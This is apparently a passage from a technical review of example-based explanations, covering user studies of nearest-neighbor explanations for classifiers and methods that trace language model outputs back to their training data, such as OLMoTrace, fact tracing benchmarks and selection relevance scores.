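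An irrelevant neighbor might still hurt people's opinion of a model more than a random highlight would. A highlighted word at least comes from the text, and a reader may find some significance in it, while a neighbor like "Please find" has nothing to do with most sentences. None of these studies showed people the same example repeatedly, as a parser with a large hub would. Someone who keeps seeing the hub might decide that the parser is broken, or might stop reading the examples and go on using the parser.

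Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups of users the same parser predictions, with neighbors chosen by cosine similarity for one group and by the dot product for the other. If the argument is right, the second group should reject more of the correct links. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that bad examples lead users to reject accurate models is plausible but unproven.

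### Convincing examples beside wrong predictions

There is more evidence for the opposite danger. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that example-based explanations often increased people's reliance on predictions, including incorrect ones. This effect was small with familiar digits, since people could read them on their own.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the digit task with numerals from Kannada, an Indian language whose script their participants did not know. All 96 participants judged both kinds of digits, always with three nearest neighbors, and 43% of the readings were wrong. The percentages below leave out neutral ratings.

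| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people judged correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that people judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of wrong readings (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness of neighbors beside wrong readings (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the errors in the unfamiliar script, yet they rated the neighbors shown with those errors at least as helpful as the ones shown with familiar digits. Their trust in the system did not differ between the scripts. Because everyone saw neighbors, the study can't show whether people would have caught more errors without them.

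Experiments with photographs did include that comparison. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 non-specialists whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels, and others saw the three nearest training images with the predicted label. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of those were wrong because the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to fool the classifier.

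| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Seeing neighbors gave users the highest accuracy on everyday objects but significantly reduced it on dog breeds. In one of the everyday photographs, the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. The lorikeets shown as neighbors had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so users could see that the label was wrong. Poor matches are therefore useful when the prediction is wrong, although in the argument from distrust they are only a problem. With dogs, the neighbors often came from a breed almost identical to the correct one, and most people couldn't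 tell the two apart.

The harm to dog identification came from the altered photographs. On ordinary photographs, people shown neighbors were right 82.9% of the time, when each kind of photograph is weighted by how often it occurs in the full dataset. They did better than every other group and an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold (81.1%).

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, ran a larger study with 709 users, about 60 for each method and dataset. One of their classifiers took a vote among the 20 nearest training images and showed users up to five that had the winning label. Another, CHM-Corr, compared small patches of the images and marked the five pairs that matched best. The table gives the results for 200 species of birds, with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.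 The 96% figure follows from the other results.

| Users saw | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbors | 33.2% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbors with matching patches marked | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% |

Users shown plain neighbors accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions, even though they also saw what share of the 20 votes the label had won. Each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different images, which may explain part of the difference in results. The evidence that marking patches helps is stronger, because another group saw the CHM-Corr neighbors with the marks hidden and reached only 65.7%.

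The marks also made users reject more of the correct predictions. The researchers suspect that some marks fell on background or other uninformative patches, which made users less confident in the classifier. If so, odd-looking reasons led people to reject correct answers, which is the closest these studies come to confirming the argument from distrust. But the marks also led users to reject wrong answers, and on this mix of images the gain was larger than the loss.

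On everyday objects, the group without examples did best, at 81.6%, and the group with plain neighbors did worst, at 75.8%. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, but in that study every group saw predictions from the same classifier.

### Training a model on human judgments of similarity

A neighbor can also mislead because the network and the user disagree about what looks similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to remove this disagreement during training. They showed people a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. If people chose image a over image b for reference r, the network had to minimize

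max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

where d is the Euclidean distance between representations. If a is at distance 3 from the reference and b at distance 2.5, this loss is 1.5. It reaches zero once a is closer than b by at least 1. The researchers gave it the same weight as the usual loss for predicting labels, so a single representation had to serve both purposes.

They tested the method with 4,000 human judgments on telling butterflies from moths and 2,000 on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the main display, participants without medical training saw one training image from each class and no prediction, and had to choose the class. About 30 people did the butterfly task in each condition.

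| Training images shown | Butterfly or moth | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifiers were over 97% accurate, but their neighbors were no more useful than random images for X-rays and much worse for butterflies. An accurate model can therefore retrieve examples that make people less accurate. Training on human judgments corrected this. But when people compared the new neighbors from the predicted class with those from the ordinary classifiers, they preferred the new ones only 53% of the time for butterflies, and the preference for X-rays was not statistically significant. This comparison left out the neighbor from the other class, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

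Human judgments help only if people notice features that matter for the label. Liu and colleagues simulated this with drawings of two fictional insects that differ in head and body size. When the simulated person looked only at tail length and texture, which are unrelated to the class, accuracy was 75.9% with the new neighbors and 75.3% with ordinary ones. When the person weighted all four features equally, accuracy was 100% with the new neighbors and 92.9% with ordinary ones. Who provides the judgments would matter for tasks in which experts rely on details that other people overlook.

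It would be easier to find convincing neighbors with a second model trained only to imitate human similarity. Liu and colleagues object that this would persuade people without justifying the prediction, because the neighbors would come from a different representation than the prediction. They also tested a deliberately persuasive display, which paired the nearest image of the predicted class with the farthest image of the other class. This display produced the highest accuracy, 97.8% for butterflies and 90.0% for X-rays. But it steers people toward the model's answer, so it would mislead them whenever the model was wrong, and the researchers advise against using it.

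### Neighbors from competing classes and other displays

When all the neighbors have the predicted label, users don't see examples of the alternatives. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the number of examples at five but took one from each of the five classes the classifier ranked most probable. For a bird labeled a Caspian tern, users would also see the closest images of other, very similar terns. The researchers showed these examples to 27 people and showed another 33 people five neighbors from the predicted class alone.

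| Five neighbors from | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| The five most probable classes | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

Seeing neighbors from competing classes more than doubled the share of errors that users caught, but it also made them doubt more correct predictions. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model errs. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but the model is right for 88.6% of bird photographs. If users caught errors and doubted correct predictions as often as they did in the study, then at that accuracy they would judge 83.2% of predictions correctly with neighbors from the predicted class and 76.3% with neighbors from competing classes. Both figures are lower than the 88.6% they would get by accepting every prediction.

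On these figures, competing classes improve overall accuracy only if the model is right less than about 71% of the time. For a model that is right 88.6% of the time, they are still the better choice if accepting a wrong prediction does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That might be true when the error is a missed tumor, but probably not when it is a misnamed bird.

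When people see examples from several classes, each class can also look like a reasonable answer. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020) shows the nearest prototypes from several classes, which for a photograph of a classroom included a bedroom and a conference room. In a large dataset, each of these classes is likely to contain a scene resembling the photograph. The method therefore adds heatmaps of the pixels that support each match. It can also flag inputs that are unlike the training data.

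Such a flag would be useful when nothing in the training data is close. Users can often see that a photograph is a poor match, as with the lorikeets, but distance is harder to judge for X-rays or grammatical links. Displaying the raw distance may not help much. Lai and Tan found that workers were more likely to follow a classifier's predictions when told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was poor. Workers understood frequencies such as "5 out of 10" better. A system could also express distance as a frequency, for example by showing that only 2 in 100 training examples are this far from their own nearest neighbor. Both this format and the length of the display would need testing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

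Another option is to ask people only about the uncertain cases. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the classifier labeled the images it was confident about and people labeled the rest. For everyday objects, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points over the classifiers alone. For birds, it made almost no difference, and with plain nearest neighbors it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

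### Reported trust and measured decisions

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies of all kinds of explanations. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on tests of understanding. In the Kannada study, people found the neighbors helpful but missed most of the errors. In the digit experiments, trust surveys showed no effect of neighbors, although they made errors look more acceptable.

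Automatic scores can mislead as well. In the 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues compared three standard heatmap scores with the accuracy of people using the heatmaps and found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. Hanawa and colleagues did not make this comparison for their class and subclass tests, so a high score on those tests doesn't show that the examples would improve anyone's decisions.

The task limits how much an explanation can help. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the whole input gains nothing from an explanation computed from that input and the prediction. Explanations help only because people fail to use all the information they have. They therefore recommend first measuring how well people do without explanations. Workers judging hotel reviews had much to gain, because they did little better than chance. People judging whether product reviews were positive,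 in a second dataset, already used most of the available information, and explanations added almost nothing.

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to replace participants with language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs a model to act as a study participant. In one task, the model gets a census record, a classifier's prediction and the two nearest training examples, and must predict the true label. Researchers could use this method to compare many displays cheaply before trying the best ones on people. But a language model may have more information about census data than a typical participant does, and different examples may change its answers. Even if simulated participants ranked the displays in the same order as people, they could accept far more or far fewer wrong predictions than people do.

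## Retrieved training text as an explanation of language model output

Most of the methods so far explain a single label. A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so a retrieved example has no label to share with it, and the class and subclass tests don't apply. The training set is also far larger. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Many documents appear more than ten times, so the few nearest documents that a reader has time to read could all be copies of one page.

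### Retrieval that changes the next word

Some language models do compute their output from retrieved text, much as the parser and the entity recognizer do. A well-known early design is the nearest neighbor language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues described in 2019 in *Generalization through Memorization*. An ordinary language model first processes the training text. For every position, the system stores the model's representation of the preceding words together with the word that came next. To continue a new text, it finds the k stored contexts closest to the current one and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−d), where d is the squared Euclidean distance. Adding up the weights for each next word gives a probability p_kNN, which the system mixes with the model's own probability p_LM:

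p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Peru is", and the model alone gives "Cusco" a probability of 0.5 and "Lima" 0.4. The system retrieves three contexts at distances 1, 2 and 3. The first two continue with "Lima" and the third with "Cusco", so p_kNN is 0.91 for "Lima" and 0.09 for "Cusco". With λ = 0.25, the final probabilities are 0.53 for "Lima" and 0.40 for "Cusco". The retrieved contexts changed the top answer from "Cusco" to "Lima", and a user can check that they contributed 0.23 of the 0.53.

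The other 0.30 comes from learned weights, so the contexts are only a partial explanation. The original system used 1,024 neighbors for each token, so a 458-token answer would involve up to 468,992 retrieved contexts.

Retrieved text also affects the output in retrieval-augmented generation, which adds documents to the prompt before the model answers. These documents usually come from a database or the web rather than the training data. The network combines them internally, so each document's effect on the output can't be read from a simple sum.

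By contrast, some tools search the training data only to display matching text. They run after the model has finished its answer, so the search doesn't affect the answer.

### Searching the training data after the model has answered

OLMoTrace searches for word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's full training data. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To find the longest match starting at a given token, the system looks up where the answer text from that token onward would fall in this order. One of the two neighboring entries must begin with the longest match. A lookup takes about 40 steps in each of the index's 12 parts, and the system can run the lookups for all tokens at once.

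Many matches are ordinary phrases, so the system multiplies the frequencies of each phrase's tokens in the training data and keeps the phrases with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. A phrase of two rare tokens, each with a frequency of 0.00001, has a product of 10⁻¹⁰, so it ranks ahead of a phrase of three common tokens with frequencies of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, whose product is 3 × 10⁻⁵. For each phrase it keeps, the system retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten contain the phrase. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by their word overlap with the prompt and answer together. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

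Liu and colleagues asked a human expert to rate the relevance of the top five documents for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text on brain cancer symptoms would score 0 and one on a symptom specific to breast cancer would score 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The researchers then improved the settings using GPT-4o as the judge. In the final version, 55% of the top five documents scored 2 or 3, so on average about two of the five were still off topic or too general.

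These ratings concern a document's topic, not whether the model learned anything from it. Liu and colleagues chose to match words because they assumed that documents sharing words with an answer are likely to have influenced it, but they did not test this assumption. They warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

A search by meaning can also find sources that use different words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling passes every prediction through a layer of concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Each possible token's score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so the concepts shown to a user are part of the computation, unlike the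 training examples that the search retrieves.

The search covers about 11 billion passages of training text, each stored as a vector of 1,024 numbers computed by a separate embedding model. To explain a passage of output, the system averages Steerling's own representations over that passage, producing a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network converts this average into a vector in the same space as the stored ones, and the search returns the training passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.

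The researchers trained this small network to reproduce the embedding model's vector for the same passage. If it did so perfectly, the search would return the same results as the embedding model alone, whichever language model had written the passage. Starting from Steerling's representations therefore doesn't make the results specific to Steerling. Searches among raw inputs have the same weakness, which is why they fail the randomization test.

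Madsen and colleagues describe the search as a stand-in for influence, which would be intractable to compute at this scale, and not as a faithful or causal account. They tested the index, which compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64. When they searched for each of 1,000 stored passages, that passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The compression therefore loses little, but this doesn't show that the passages retrieved for an answer had any part in producing it.

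### Finding the text behind a fact

Researchers can test such searches on facts whose sources they know. *TRAK* (2023) describes this task, called fact tracing, as identifying the training examples that cause a language model to state a fact. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on the existing FTRACE benchmark, using 285 facts with ten supporting texts each and 5,000 irrelevant texts. They measured recall, the share of supporting texts that a method ranked in its top 50. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 reached 0.866 and the cosine similarity of hidden states reached 0.370.

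Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE favors word overlap because its supporting texts closely resemble the questions. They built a second test by replacing the correct answer in some training examples with a false one. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, came from Canada. After training on such examples, a model completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". The task was to find the altered examples, which often share few words with the prompt.

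The researchers also removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered answer and retrained the model. They used prompts that had produced the false answer in all five runs before the removal. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. LESS is a variant of grad-cos.

| Method | Recall on FTRACE | Recall on altered facts | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
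| Hidden-state cosine | 0.370 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Grad-cos | 0.257 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Grad-dot | 0.013 | 0.226 | 32.5% |

BM25 led on FTRACE but trailed by a wide margin on the altered facts, so neither benchmark alone shows which method is better. Hidden-state similarity and grad-cos retrieved equally many altered examples, but removing the examples retrieved by grad-cos eliminated nearly all the false answers, while removing those retrieved by hidden-state similarity left a fifth of them. Recall counts the top 50 examples, but only ten were removed, which may explain part of the difference. Jiao and colleagues did not report a comparison with removing random examples, so retraining alone could account for some of each drop in false answers.

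They ran a similar removal experiment on FTRACE. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 39.3% of the time when retrained without BM25's ten highest-ranked texts, and 29.3% of the time when retrained without those chosen by LESS, although LESS had found almost none of the supporting texts. The answer therefore doesn't always depend on the text that best states the fact. A model this size had probably seen many of the facts before this training began, in which case the supporting texts added little.

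Similarity can also retrieve text that shows the opposite behavior. In another test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 harmful conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and ranked all of them by hidden-state similarity to other harmful conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.585 when they added conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request, which look much like the harmful conversations because the requests are similar.

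In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used invented facts so that the models could not have learned them earlier. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then trained nine existing models further on these articles. For each article, they also wrote "anti-documents" with the same topic and much of the same wording, but without the facts needed to answer the test questions. For example, if an article says that an invented bridge opened in 1911, an anti-document might describe the same bridge without giving the year. A search that only matches topics would rank the anti-document highly.

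The researchers asked the questions plainly and in four altered forms. A search succeeded if the source article, or a rewritten version with the same facts, was among the top ten documents. The table gives the average success rate across the nine models, in percent.

| Form of the question | Best of 11 existing searches | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
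| Content words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Unrelated text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column favors the existing searches, because it gives the best result among the 11 for each model and form of question. BM25 was not one of the 11, and the only method based on word overlap was MinHash, which compares the whole set of phrases in two texts. MinHash almost always failed on the two newest 8-billion-parameter models, as we would expect when one text is an answer of a few words and the other is an article. The results therefore don't show how BM25 would have done.

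SteerFuse combines ordinary text similarity with a comparison inside the model. It averages the model's hidden states over a document, then measures how closely this average points in the direction of the answer's tokens. The internal comparison added little, since text similarity accounted for about 96% of the benefit of combining the two. The internal comparison helped most when the researchers had replaced the question's content words.

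The trained scorer did better because it learned from answers with known sources, with anti-documents among the wrong choices. The researchers had this training data only because they wrote the articles themselves, and nobody has such data for an ordinary model trained on web text. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

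### Choosing a few documents among near-copies

A good ranking can still produce a poor list if the top documents repeat each other. Schoenegger and Roth score a list as a whole, by testing how well the gradients of the selected documents can reconstruct the gradient of the output. If g is the output's gradient and g₁ to g_k are the gradients of the k selected documents, their selection relevance score is

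10 log₁₀ (average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − (t₁g₁ + … + t_k g_k)‖²)

The researchers fit the weights t₁ to t_k separately for each output. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so a user can read them as each document's relative importance. The score is in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros, and every additional 10 dB divides the squared error by ten.

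For example, suppose the output's gradient is (2, 1). A document with gradient (3, 0) scores 4.0 dB alone, and adding an exact copy of it does not change the score. Adding a document with gradient (1, 2) makes the reconstruction perfect, because the average of (3, 0) and (1, 2) is (2, 1). A set of documents therefore scores higher when the documents complement each other.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on instructions and answers. For 1,000 test texts, they selected documents from about 86,600 training examples, using two gradient-based estimates of influence (DataInf and LESS) and BM25. The table gives the scores for lists of ten documents.

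| How the ten documents were chosen | Score (dB) |
|---|---|
| Most influential by DataInf | −22.87 |
| Most influential by LESS | −22.28 |
| At random | −2.57 |
| Least influential by either estimate | −0.14 |
| Highest word overlap (BM25) | +22.24 |
| BM25, also rewarding coverage | up to +30.00 |

The most influential documents scored far worse than random ones, partly because of the formula. The weights add up to one, so they can't shrink every long gradient. If the output's gradient is (1, 0) and the only selected document has the gradient (10, 0), the score is −19.1 dB even though the two point in the same direction. A document with almost no gradient gets about 0 dB, whatever it contains. At −22.87 dB, the squared error is 194 times the squared length of the output's gradient, so the reconstruction must be at least about 13 times as long as that gradient.

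Schoenegger and Roth give a different explanation for why the least influential documents do well. Removing these documents is least likely to change the model's prediction, so they conflict least with the aim of supporting it. This makes them harmless but uninformative, and at −0.14 dB they still do slightly worse than a vector of zeros.

BM25's score of +22.24 dB means the squared error was 0.6% of the gradient's squared length. Near-copies of the test text would produce such scores, since identical texts have identical gradients.

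The coverage method reduces repetition within the list. It starts from the 100 highest-ranked documents and measures coverage by adding up, for each of the 100, its similarity to the closest document already selected. At each step, it picks the document with the highest value of

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

where a higher-ranked document has a lower cost and λ sets the importance of coverage. Suppose there are three documents: A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to both. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself. Once the method has picked A, adding B would raise coverage by 0.1 and adding C would raise it by 0.9. If B costs 2 and C costs 3, then at λ = 0.5 B gets 0.74 and C gets 0.80, so the method picks C. At λ = 0, which ignores coverage, it would pick B.

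BM25 scored best at λ = 0.5. Using coverage alone lowered its score to 15.5 dB because this ignored how well a document matched the output. Coverage helped the influence estimates much less, and their lists of highly influential documents all stayed below −18 dB.

To check the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the selected documents, and a copy of it on the same number of random documents. They then measured how much more probable the original output was under the first model than under the copy. The correlation between this difference and the score was only 0.09 across all lists, but 0.58 among lists scoring above 0 dB. Most of those lists probably came from BM25, so the higher correlation is little evidence about lists based on influence.

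The check is also similar to the score, because a small training step on documents whose gradients resemble the output's should make that output more probable. The check shows what the documents would teach the model now rather than during its original training. Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that the documents BM25 found may have had little or no influence during that training, for instance because the model had already learned their content. They consider relevance necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and they did not test whether people find the lists useful.

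### Whether shared wording explains an answer

Word matching works best for long, unusual phrases. If a model writes a distinctive sentence that occurs in its training data, it probably learned the wording there, because two writers rarely produce the same long sentence independently. The match also lets a user check the source. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page to see whether it was reliable.

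Even then, the match doesn't identify which document mattered, because removing a few of many copies may hardly change the model. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which the search doesn't return. The matching page can even contradict the answer, since an article debunking a claim often repeats it word for word.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error, where the search misses a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another tracing system. A system scores 100 if it always ranks the true source first and 50 if it always ranks it second.

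The location of the matches within the answer also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. A low share is partly expected because decisions are short. But a user who wants to know why the model judged an act wrong would mostly see sources for the phrases around that judgment.

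A comparison with human writing would help show how much a match means. Researchers could run the same search on passages that people wrote after the training data was collected, so the passages can't have influenced the data. Those passages would still contain matches, because people reuse common phrases. Only matches that are longer or more frequent in the model's answers than in these passages would suggest that the model had learned the wording from the data.

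Testing whether the retrieved text caused an answer requires training a model without that text or any copies and paraphrases of it. This is impractical for a model trained on trillions of tokens, but feasible with small models and invented facts. In the experiments that come closest to this test, by Jiao and colleagues, the method that found the most supporting text on FTRACE was not the one whose retrieved text most affected the model's answers.
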